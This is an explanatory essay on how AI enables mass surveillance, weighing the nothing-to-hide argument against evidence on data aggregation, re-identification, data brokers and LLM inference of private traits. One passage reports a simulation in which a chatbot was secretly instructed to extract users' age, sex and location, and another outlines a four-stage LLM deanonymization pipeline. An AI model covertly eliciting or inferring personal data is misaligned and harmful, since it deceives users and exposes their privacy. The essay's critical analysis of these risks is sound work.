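# AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance and the Nothing-to-Hide Argument

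## The nothing-to-hide argument and what it assumes

The nothing-to-hide argument is the claim that surveillance harms only people with wrongdoing to conceal, so the innocent have no reason to object. It tends to come up when the public learns of a program that collects data about everybody, such as the numbers they dial or their faces on camera. An early version appears in Henry James's 1888 novel *The Reverberator*, where a character reasons that if people whose affairs have come out did something bad, he can't pity them, and if they didn't, they have no reason to make a fuss. The British government later used a shorter version as a campaign slogan for its street cameras: "If you've got nothing to hide, you've got nothing to fear."

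Both examples come from *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007), by Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University. Shortly before he wrote it, American newspapers had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was wiretapping Americans' calls without warrants and had obtained customer records from several major phone companies. Many people were outraged, but many others said that they had nothing to hide, and Solove wanted to know how good an answer that was.

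Many people still accept the nothing-to-hide argument. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, reported a poll of 2,000 British adults commissioned by a biometric security firm. In it, 54% agreed that people who have committed no crime should not worry about police use of live facial recognition, while 61% feared that errors could wrongly implicate them. These figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of the sample accepted the argument while doubting its assumption that innocent people won't be wrongly implicated.

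### The crude form and the quick retorts

In its crude form, the argument is a person's claim that he has nothing to hide, so others may watch him if they like. When Solove asked his blog readers how they would respond, they sent many replies. Some asked whether the speaker had curtains, whether they could see his credit card bills for the last year, or whether they could photograph him naked and show his neighbors. Asking for his email password makes the same point. These questions refute the literal claim because each concerns something the speaker would keep private even though there is nothing wrong with it.

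Few people literally believe they have nothing to hide. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 US adult citizens in June about what would happen if all their personal information online became public. Only 7% thought it would have no effect or do them good, while 44% thought it would be really bad or ruin their lives.

The retorts are weak because no intelligence agency proposes to show anyone's photograph to the neighbors. An agency that logs phone numbers learns that somebody called her parents and a pizza shop. Solove objects that naked bodies and deep secrets are relevant only if the program in question is likely to expose them, and a phone-records program mostly isn't. The retorts also don't address the preference itself. If someone really doesn't mind being surveilled, there is little to argue about, but she can't waive the interests of everyone else in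 the database.

So a defender has to make the general claim that no law-abiding person has anything to hide. Judge Richard Posner gave this version an economic basis. He argued that people who complain about lost privacy mostly want the power to conceal discreditable facts about themselves, much as a seller conceals the defects in his goods, and that the law has no reason to help them. This goes too far as well. People also conceal things that do them no discredit, such as an illness, because they are embarrassed or think it is nobody's business.

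### The strongest form

The version Solove takes seriously gives up the idea that innocent people have no secrets. It runs roughly like this:

1. A surveillance program discloses particular pieces of information, such as the numbers a person dials. It does not disclose her whole life.
2. Only a few officials see those pieces, and perhaps only computers do.
3. Such pieces seldom embarrass a law-abiding person, and where they do, the small audience limits the damage.
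4. The people with the strongest reason to hide them are breaking the law, and they have no legitimate claim to concealment.
5. Detecting and preventing terrorist attacks is worth a great deal, so it outweighs whatever modest privacy interest is left.

Much of the support for step 2 comes from Posner, who argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through private data cannot in itself invade privacy, and that it keeps people from reading most of the data.

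Solove calls this argument formidable, and it is, because it weighs the loss of privacy against the gain in security instead of flatly denying any loss. A critic who finds one innocent person embarrassed by surveillance has shown only a small harm to set against thousands of lives. The public is split on this trade in the abstract. In YouGov's survey, 34% would sacrifice more personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, 38% would not, and the rest were unsure.

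### Privacy as secrecy

Solove thinks the nothing-to-hide argument wrongly assumes that privacy is a form of secrecy, the right to hide bad things. A critic who responds by listing what innocent people might want to hide has already accepted that premise. For Solove, "privacy" covers a family of problems that resemble one another without sharing any one feature, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) groups sixteen of these problems into four categories. The examples below are from Enterprivacy Consulting Group's chart of the taxonomy.

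| Group | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Surveillance, interrogation | A job interviewer asks about marital status |
| Processing | Aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use, exclusion | A company uses customers' call histories, without telling them, to reorder its phone queue |
| Dissemination | Breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation, distortion | A creditor reports a paid bill as unpaid |
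| Invasion | Intrusion, decisional interference | A payment processor declines purchases of contraceptives |

Several of these harms don't involve secrets. The customer in the phone queue may not care who knows how often she called, but she has still lost something, because the company is making decisions about her that she can't see or contest. Solove calls this exclusion, and he found it in the NSA's phone database, which the agency kept secret for years and which nobody outside could check for errors. He also found aggregation there, where small facts together reveal more than each does alone, and secondary use, where data collected for one purpose is used for another. He thought Kafka's *The Trial* was a better guide to the resulting helplessness than Orwell.

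Courts have had trouble with harms of this kind. After the September 11 attacks, several airlines broke their own privacy policies by giving passenger records to federal agencies, and passengers sued one of them, Northwest Airlines. The court rejected their contract claim, in part because they had alleged no damages from the breach. In Solove's view, the harm was the broken promise and the passengers' lack of any say.

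The law professor Ann Bartow complained that the taxonomy was too dry and did not have enough "dead bodies." Solove answered that most privacy problems involve none, and compared them to pollution, which builds up through many small acts by different people. That is a fair reply to a demand for horror stories, but pollution can be measured, and Solove measures very little in the 2007 essay. He concedes that concrete evidence of deterred speech is hard to find and that outsiders do not know precisely what the NSA's data mining reveals. He establishes that the nothing-to-hide argument leaves out some harms, but a defender could accept all sixteen problems and still maintain that, in a given program, they do very little harm.

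Solove also objects that people tend to weigh privacy as one individual's interest against security as everyone's, so privacy nearly always loses. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he argues that society protects individuals because doing so benefits society, which makes privacy a social interest too. He adds that the choice is seldom between a program and no program, because a government can do almost any kind of investigating with a warrant. The security side should therefore count only the effectiveness a program would lose if a judge had to approve its searches and rules limited what it could gather, unless those limits would make the program unworkable. This last point is the most damaging to the strong form of the argument, because it removes most of the security benefit from the comparison without disputing the value of stopping an attack.

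### Targeted and mass surveillance

How much the argument has to justify depends on whom a program watches. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), defines targeted surveillance as presupposing prior suspicion of a person or an organization. A detective who taps a suspect's phone may be wrong about the suspect, but he had some reason to pick that phone. Mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing data about whole populations, without prior suspicion of the individuals in them. Most of that data belongs to people nobody suspects of anything, and they are the ones being told they have nothing to hide. Americans care about the difference. Only 6% of YouGov's respondents said it was always acceptable for the government to monitor a citizen's emails, but another 59% would accept it when the person is under investigation for a crime.

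In practice, bulk and targeted collection are hard to separate. A 2014 US presidential directive implied that collection was targeted whenever the agency used a search term to narrow it. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) pointed out that collection using the term "Syria" would then count as targeted, even though it would include vast numbers of people of no intelligence value. The Council preferred to call collection "bulk" if a significant portion of the data is unrelated to current targets, but admitted that "significant" is vague and that there is no clear boundary. Timing complicates the distinction further because, as FRA observes, an agency can also pick its target after collecting and filtering the data.

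Live facial recognition combines targeted and mass surveillance. British police use it to look for people on a watchlist, but the camera does so by scanning the faces of people as they pass, as the UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) explains. Britain's former system for intercepting international communications also combined the two. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) that the system's warrants named no person or premises. The intelligence agency chose the cables most likely to carry foreign communications of interest and, it appeared, intercepted everything that flowed across them. Analysts could open only the items that search terms had pulled into an index.

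FRA records that David Anderson, as Britain's reviewer of terrorism legislation, insisted in 2016 that bulk powers of this sort differ from "mass surveillance." He had a point, because a stored message that nobody opens differs from one an official has read. The Court treated the matter as one of degree. According to The Data Brief's *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021), it held that the right to private life applies from the moment of interception, and that the interference grows as an agency filters, examines and keeps what it has taken.

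Agencies have a serious reason for wanting everyone's records. If an agency discovers today that a man is a terrorist, it can trace whom he called last year only if somebody stored the records of those calls. The National Research Council concluded that no software technique can fully replace bulk collection for such questions about the past. It left open whether the benefit of bulk collection justifies the loss of privacy.

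### What AI changes

For a long time, limits on human attention protected most of the people in these databases. The *Joint Statement* of the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that the NSA "touches" about 1.6% of the world's internet traffic and that its analysts look at 0.00004%, or one part in 40,000 of what it touches. Agencies narrowed their attention partly to obey the rules and partly because they had limited resources. Bruce Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) was early to describe what would follow once resources no longer limited them. Schneier, a security technologist, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Computers had made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed a person to listen and make sense of the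 conversation. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that can read, summarize and draw conclusions from unstructured material, can do that work instead. It can summarize an hour's meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. Some of the tools were still primitive when he wrote, and they have improved enormously since. Step 2 of the strong argument, that few people see the data, was therefore true partly because reading was expensive and partly because the law restricted it. There may still be only a few officials with access, but each of them can now ask questions about everybody's messages.

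### Six assumptions

Underneath the argument's versions lie six assumptions about how surveillance works. All six are claims about facts, so evidence can count against them.

1. **Harmless records stay harmless when combined.** The strong form judges disclosures one at a time, a phone number here and a purchase there. If the pieces together show something that a person would want to conceal, then judging them singly gives too low a total.
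2. **People reveal only what they choose to disclose.** Someone who says that her records contain nothing sensitive has looked at what is in them. A system may be able to derive a fact that appears in none of them, which is known as inference.
3. **The system rarely mistakes the innocent for the guilty.** The computer is supposed to move on when it sees nothing suspicious, but an innocent person's calls or travel can look suspicious. Solove adds that data mining tries to predict conduct, and it is hard to refute something one has not yet done. Many people trust that a closer look would clear them: 46% of YouGov's respondents would hand over their phone and computer if investigated for a crime they did not commit, against 34% who would not.
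4. **Innocent people act the same when watched.** If they refrain from lawful speech or conduct because they fear the consequences of being observed, that is a chilling effect. Solove thought that most people probably would not be chilled, apart from those with unpopular opinions or disfavored associates. The loss in his view falls on everyone, because the public hears a narrower range of views.
5. **Data serve only the purpose given.** The strong form sets a loss of privacy against the prevention of terrorism. Once an agency uses the same records for something less important, the old comparison no longer justifies what it is doing.
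6. **Only wrongdoers need fear those who hold the data.** Opinion on this seems to follow trust. In the UK government's survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, but support ran from 81% among those who trusted the police completely down to 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

The crude form of the argument doesn't need the first two assumptions. Solove grants that aggregation is not much of a problem for a person who truly has nothing to hide, and the same must be true of inference, since there is no secret to infer. But a false match can still get that person taken to a police station, and an official with a grudge can still make trouble for her.

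| Assumption | Crude form: "I have nothing to hide" | General form: no law-abiding person has | Strong form: small loss, large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Combined records stay harmless | Not needed | Needed, unless everything people conceal is discreditable | Needed |
| 2. Only chosen disclosures | Not needed | Needed, with the same exception | Needed |
| 3. Few mistakes | Needed | Needed | Needed |
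| 4. Unchanged behavior | Needed for the speaker only | Needed | Needed |
| 5. One purpose | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 6. Safe holders | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The strong form of the argument needs all six assumptions, but they only have to be roughly true. A handful of false matches or a few silenced protesters would refute the claim that the innocent have nothing to fear, but not the claim that they lose little and gain a lot. To refute the second claim, a critic has to show that such failures are common or serious enough to change the balance for a particular program. A defender has to show that the program catches enough dangerous people to justify what everyone else loses.

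## How harmless records combine into a revealing profile

The strong form of the nothing-to-hide argument is right that individual records, such as a phone number or a purchase, are mostly harmless. Its first assumption is that they stay harmless when combined. However, the office that coordinates American intelligence warned in a public statement that data people often see as not especially sensitive can raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns once aggregated (ODNI, 2024).

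### From scattered records to a pattern of life

Suppose a woman who has never broken the law appears in four databases. A weather app logs her phone's location under an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. A supermarket records her purchases under the email address on her loyalty card. The county has the deed to her house on file, and a company with cameras in parking lots has pictures of her license plate.

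To combine these records, an analyst needs something that two of them share. If the person they describe once typed her email address into a shopping app that also reads her phone's advertising ID, that app's records connect her groceries to her movements. When no identifier matches, the analyst can match other facts. For example, if her phone spends almost every night at one address, the deed to that address can supply her name. Fog Data Science, which sells location histories, claims that it collects no names or email addresses. But *Surveillance for Sale* (Chin, 2023) points out that a long enough history can show where a phone's owner sleeps.

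Once all the records carry one woman's name, the analyst sorts them by time. After a few months, the timeline shows when she leaves for work, whom she sees on weekends and which church she attends. Intelligence analysts call this a pattern of life, and they use it to predict where she will be next Tuesday and to spot any break in her routine. The weather app's location data shows only that she spent three Thursday mornings at a fertility clinic. A stranger who combines those visits with her pharmacy purchases and her absences from the office can infer that she is probably having fertility treatment, which she may not have told even her mother about.

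Software has combined records this way for years. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how intelligence agencies used platforms such as Palantir's Gotham to fuse separate data streams. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link records across government and commercial databases and find connections nobody had noticed. These tools typically looked for a shared name or telephone number, and analysts first had to sort the material into categories. LLMs require neither, since they can also match people by the content and style of their writing.

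### How few facts single out one person

Matching by facts works only if the facts fit one person. How much a fact narrows the search is usually measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates, like the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits them evenly. Singling out one of about 340 million Americans takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3 bits. The bits from independent facts add up, and three answers from an ordinary registration form supply more than that.

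| Fact | Possible values | Bits, if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | About 33,000 | 15.0 |
| Date of birth | About 29,200 (80 years of days) | 14.8 |
| Sex | 2 | 1.0 |
| All three | About 1.9 billion | 30.8 |

Some people will share a combination by chance, even when the data contain more bits of information than are needed to give everyone a different one. If Americans were spread evenly, each ZIP code would have about 10,300 residents, and each resident would have one of 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that no one else in a resident's ZIP code shares their combination would then be (1 − 1/58,400)^10,300, or about 84%.

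ZIP codes vary widely in population, which lowers the figure because most people live in the populous ones. Suppose half of all ZIP codes had 1,000 residents and the other half 19,600. The average would still be 10,300, but only about 73% of people would be unique. Ages also cluster, especially in college towns and on military bases. In the 2000 census, a 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton in California shared his age and ZIP code with 4,099 other men. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, used that census's counts by sex, age and ZIP code area, assumed that births fall evenly over the year, and found that 63.3% of people were unique.

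Golle's 63% is a better estimate than the more famous 87%, which comes from *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. That paper used the 1990 census, for which Golle's method gives only 61%. Golle could not explain the discrepancy, though he suspected that the 1990 tables were too coarse. Much of it probably comes from how Sweeney counted, rather than from uneven ZIP codes, since both studies used real populations. She divided each ZIP code into age groups and counted everyone in a group as likely unique if the group had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. This ignores people who share a combination by chance. All 37,077 residents of ZIP code 10475 in New York counted as likely unique, because every age group there fell under the limit. But with about 56,000 possible combinations, at most about half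 of those residents would really have had one to themselves.

Golle also measured how much depends on detail:

| What the record gives, besides sex | Unique within a ZIP code | Unique within a county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

A hospital that publishes birth years instead of full birth dates protects nearly all its patients against this attack. But people can still be easy to narrow down even when their details aren't unique. County and full birth date place 43.6% of Americans in groups of five or fewer.

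A record can be unique to one person without containing a name, but a voter list can supply the name. Sweeney bought the list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20, and it gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. In *Is Data De-Identification Dead?*, Geist recounts that in 1997 Sweeney matched voter rolls with hospital records stripped of names and found the medical history of the state's governor. Her team had less success in a later test on ordinary people. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, about 579 volunteers in a genome project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. Volunteers could not have known beforehand whether they would be identified.

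### Places and phone calls

Rounding off a birth date works because the form has only three fields, but a phone's location history can have thousands of entries, which makes it much harder to anonymize by removing detail. The standard study, *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013), used fifteen months of records for 1.5 million people, with each person's position given by the hour and only to the nearest phone antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth, because uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution.

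Critics replied that a dataset of 1.5 million people is small, and that in one the size of a country, more people would pass through the same four places at the same hours. One of them, El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of some 20 million people would be unique. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this by drawing larger and larger samples from three months of records for a million people. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell only from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. When they applied El Emam's method to a sample of 200,000, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 69%.

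For larger populations they had to use a model, and they estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. Their mathematical lower bound is only 22%, but it rises to 87% with a fifth point. When they varied the model's inputs widely, the lowest result for 20 million people and four points was 43%. The 93% estimate could therefore be well off, but El Emam's 1% is far too low.

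These studies measure how many people a stranger could pick out if he already knew a few of their whereabouts, as he often does. Somebody who posts a photo from a restaurant reveals a place and a time. Columbia University's *Columbia and Google Researchers Identify New Privacy Concerns for Mobility Metadata* describes research in which geotagged posts on just two apps were enough to link one person's accounts. Other people can also reveal where someone was. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that after researchers recovered the taxi IDs in a set of New York trip records, anyone could look up a celebrity's ride by the cab's number, which paparazzi photos often showed.

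Phone records reveal a great deal even without locations. They are a form of metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, but not its content. Three Stanford computer scientists, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell, asked more than 800 volunteers to install an app that copied the numbers, times and lengths of their past calls and texts. Stanford (2016) reported that the app collected records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The team concluded that telephone metadata are easy to re-identify, or link to names, in a passage quoted in Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016).

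One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, and the researchers concluded that this person probably had cardiac arrhythmia. Many people call drugstores, so that call pointed to a heart condition only when combined with the other two. Another volunteer often called both a gun dealer that advertised AR semiautomatic rifles and the support line of a company that makes them. The researchers looked for such cases in a small selection of volunteers, so the study shows that a few months of phone records can expose an illness, but not how often they do.

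It also estimated how many people one investigation could reach. NSA analysts could examine the records of anyone within two hops of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and their contacts. Someone two hops away may be linked to the suspect only because they have the same dentist. The team estimated that a single starting phone could bring in about 25,000 people.

### What brokers sell and agencies buy

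The NSA got its phone records from phone companies. Today anyone can buy much richer data from data brokers, companies that gather, package and sell personal information. They collect it from code inside apps, the automatic auctions that decide which ad a person sees, public records and one another. The average American uses almost 50 apps a month on each device, according to figures Chin cites. A 2014 Federal Trade Commission study found that one broker, Acxiom, had over 3,000 data points on almost every person in the country. CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, has addresses, vehicle registrations, job histories and utility records for at least 400 million people, which is more than the US population. Fog has advertised location histories from over 250 million American devices, and police departments could subscribe for less than $10,000 a year.

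Private buyers have used this market to expose people who broke no law. In 2021 a senior official of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops resigned after a religious publication bought location data from Grindr, a gay dating app, and outed him. The data exposed him only after someone linked them to him and his job.

Governments also buy personal data. The fullest official account is ODNI (2022), a report by a panel of outside advisers, which the office declassified in June 2023. It examines commercially available information, meaning personal data that anyone, including a government, can buy. The panel wrote that this information now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once obtain, if at all, only by targeting a particular person. A buyer could use it to identify everyone who attended a protest. Removing names offers little protection. The panel cited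 a *New York Times* investigation in which reporters obtained 50 billion location records from 12 million phones and began identifying people within minutes. They followed President Trump's movements through a member of his Secret Service detail.

The panel also admitted that the intelligence agencies did not fully know what they were buying. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, and the panel's first recommendation was that the agencies catalog their purchases. Without such a list, it is hard to see how anyone could have weighed the purchases' harm to privacy against their benefit, as the strong form of the argument requires.

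In the best-known purchase, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, which the news site Motherboard revealed in 2020, according to Just Security. The download count doesn't show how many people were in the data, and nobody outside the command knows how it used what it got. People used the app to find out when to pray, and most of them are Muslim. Knowing that a location history came from this app is therefore enough to identify an otherwise anonymous person as probably Muslim and show where they sleep.

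There is also a case for buying data. The Department of Homeland Security told the panel that CLEAR helps its analysts identify people, which lowers the risk of investigating the wrong person. The department had also used a database of academic publications to find foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their home countries' militaries. This is the kind of result that supporters of aggregation promise. The agencies' other public examples support their case less well. When the panel asked for unclassified cases, it received two, one about tracing hackers' servers and one about how disasters and disease move whole populations, and neither requires a profile of any innocent person.

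Some agencies have also limited their use of such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which receives location data from smartphones around the world, told Congress in 2021 that it keeps the American data in a separate database. Its staff need approval from lawyers and senior officials to search that database, and they had received it five times in two and a half years. This is probably the best evidence a defender has that an agency can keep a database about everybody and still leave nearly everybody alone. But it is the agency's own account of its conduct, and it covers only one agency.

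In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it still buys location data, according to *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (Techdirt, 2026). The same month, *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, 2026) described Customs and Border Protection's use of advertising data to track people's locations. Four years after the panel asked for a catalog, *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) was still urging Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what it buys.

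### "It was already public"

A defender can answer that collecting and combining these records takes nothing from anyone. Voter rolls are public, anyone in the parking lot can read a license plate, and the woman with the weather app agreed to share her location. It also seems odd to bar a detective from buying a profile that a marketer may buy.

The claim that people agree to brokers' use of their data is factually weak. Brokers mostly don't deal with the people whose data they sell, and the Federal Trade Commission found that consumers are largely unaware of them. The ODNI panel contrasted this with the phone book, which people knew was public and could stay out of by asking for an unlisted number. Far fewer people understand what brokers sell today, and even fewer can keep their data out of it.

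Even if she had read every privacy policy, she would have had to judge each disclosure without knowing what it would later be combined with. By Golle's figures, someone who gives her sex, ZIP code and year of birth has a 0.2% chance of being the only person with that combination, and adding the month and day raises the average chance to 63%. Few people think about this when they enter a birthday on a form. The harm also depends on databases that other people control and on some that don't exist yet. She may genuinely agree to each disclosure, but that doesn't show whether she would have agreed to the profile.

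The same goes for what she does in public. Patients in the clinic's waiting room saw her there, and her colleagues saw her empty desk, but none of them saw both. She relied on that separation, as everyone does, without having to keep either fact secret.

The objection is partly right. As long as these data are for sale, foreign governments can buy them too, and American agencies argue that they would be at a serious disadvantage if only they were barred from buying. The panel took this seriously and did not want to put the data off limits. Techdirt's *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data To Target And Kill* (2026) reported in May that adversaries were using brokers' location data against American troops. But this danger is a better reason to restrict sales than to let American agencies buy the data too. It also counts against the nothing-to-hide argument, because soldiers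 have good reason to hide where they sleep even though they have done nothing wrong.

The claim that combined records are valuable because they reveal so much is also in some tension with the claim that innocent people lose nothing by them. Defenders can best reply that innocent people's profiles are dull and that nobody will bother to assemble them. That was a fair prediction when assembling a profile took an analyst's time, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that it no longer holds. Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* quotes his statement that powerful AI can build a full picture of anyone from "scattered, individually innocuous data," for huge numbers of people and without an analyst's labor.

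## How AI infers what people never disclosed

The stranger who worked out that a woman was probably having fertility treatment needed no statistics, because her phone had been at a fertility clinic. Most private facts leave no such clear trace in anyone's records, but software can still estimate them by comparing a person with many others who have similar habits and did state the fact. These estimates are the main reason to doubt the second assumption behind the nothing-to-hide argument, that people reveal only what they choose to disclose.

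### Turning habits into guesses

The classic demonstration used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse pages about things such as singers, snacks or causes. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, collected the Likes and profiles of 58,466 American volunteers, along with test and survey answers for many of them. They built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a volunteer had clicked. They then compressed the columns into 100 composite scores, each representing Likes that tend to go together. Using volunteers whose answers they already had, they ran a regression to weight each score by how well it predicted a trait, such as being a Democrat. Anyone with those weights can use them to predict the trait from the Likes of a new person who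 never answered the question.

Many Likes together can predict a trait even if each one reveals little. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on Likes for popular things, such as Britney Spears, that gay users were somewhat more likely to choose. Avoiding every explicitly gay page might therefore have done little to keep a man's sexuality private.

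The study's best-known figure, 88%, is how often the model gave the gay man the higher score when it compared one gay man and one straight man picked at random. The figure is easy to misread as the model's accuracy in sorting a whole crowd, which is much harder because only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay. At that rate, a crowd of 1,000 men would include 43 gay men and 957 straight men. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that selects half of the gay men also selects about 46 straight men, so two-thirds of the men selected are straight.

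Personality was harder to predict. The strongest correlation was 0.43, for openness to experience, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means Likes and test scores share only 16% of their variance. But when people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so the Likes were almost as informative as the test.

Kosinski and his colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles, so every gay man in their sample had already disclosed it there. Men who hide that they are gay may like different pages, so the study can't show how well the model would work on them.

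### What language models find in ordinary writing

Kosinski's method needs hundreds or thousands of people with known answers for every trait it predicts. An LLM doesn't, because it has learned the relevant associations from its training text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn," a maneuver used particularly in Melbourne. GPT-4 named the city from that comment.

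To measure this ability, the researchers spent about 112 hours recording what they could infer from 520 Reddit profiles about eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times as fast.

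The 85.5% figure measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong themselves. It covers only the traits those readers were at least "quite certain" about, roughly two of the eight per profile. The profiles also came from forums chosen because people there were likely to mention personal details. Staab and colleagues therefore showed that a machine can cheaply infer what an attentive stranger could, but not that everyone's writing reveals all their personal details.

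People may give away more when they talk to chatbots. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) compared 240 conversations with their users' profiles. As expected given the subject, all but one conversation exposed at least one sensitive mental health attribute. But 33–41% of each 21-attribute profile could be recovered from conversation alone, and the first guess was right 76.5% of the time. A chatbot can also actively seek such facts. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a chatbot secretly instructed to find out users' age, sex and location guessed right 59% of the time, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

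### Guesses from advertisements

Unlike Reddit posts, the ads Facebook shows a person contain nothing that person wrote. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested what an LLM can infer about a person from those ads. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as political beliefs, religion and sexual orientation. But Facebook's software still decides who sees each ad by predicting who will respond, so different groups see different ads.

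The researchers used about 435,000 ads that a browser extension had recorded for 891 Australian volunteers, who had also filled in a questionnaire about themselves. An LLM described each ad, summarized what each browsing session suggested about the viewer, and combined the summaries into a profile. The table compares the profiles' accuracy with that of random guesses weighted by national statistics.

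| Trait | LLM, from ads alone | Guesses from national statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 41% | 15% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 9% | 8% |

This accuracy is modest for several traits, although Chen and colleagues call it alarming. Guessing that everyone works full-time would have been right 57% of the time. The party result is hard to judge because the volunteers' politics differed so much from the country's that always guessing the most common preference nationally would have been right for only 3% of them. The ads revealed almost nothing about exact income, but Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted it from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43.

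Better models won't necessarily infer every trait more accurately. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, newer models raised accuracy on gender from 60% to 76%, slightly above the average of six human raters. On party preference, they did no better than older models, and no model exceeded 32%. A single session probably contains too little political information for any model to infer party preference accurately.

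Even so, these volunteers hadn't chosen to disclose anything through their ads, because Facebook selected which ads they saw. Any browser extension with permission to read web pages, such as an ad blocker or coupon finder, could collect the same record without the user noticing.

### From traits to names

An LLM may infer that an anonymous writer is a nurse in her forties from Leeds, but this doesn't expose her until someone finds her name. That used to take a skilled investigator hours, so few people who wrote under pseudonyms had to worry about it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., February 2026) tested whether LLMs could also find the name.

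The researchers first tried an agent, an LLM that can search the web and decide its own next steps. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They had an LLM remove names, links and usernames, then gave the agent a description based on what remained. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer in nearly all the other cases. Its precision, the share of its answers that were correct, was thus 90%, and its recall, the share of all users it correctly identified, was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

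The agent did less well on two smaller groups of Reddit users, where recall was 25–52% and precision 72–90%. The researchers also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the LLM and how much from the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate pipeline that looks for matches in a fixed database, in four stages:

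1. **Extract.** An LLM reads an account's posts and summarizes whatever might help to identify the writer, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and uses them to find the closest candidates in the database.
3. **Reason.** An LLM compares the candidates on this shortlist with the account and picks the likeliest match, or none.
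4. **Calibrate.** The system scores how likely each match is to be right, and the operator sets a minimum score. A higher minimum gives fewer names, but more of them are correct.

In the main test, the pipeline tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. For comparison, the researchers adapted the method Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles. With the minimum score set so that 99% of matches were correct, the older method found 0.1% of the owners' accounts and the new pipeline found 45.1%. Without its reasoning stage, the new pipeline found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having an LLM reason about a shortlist.

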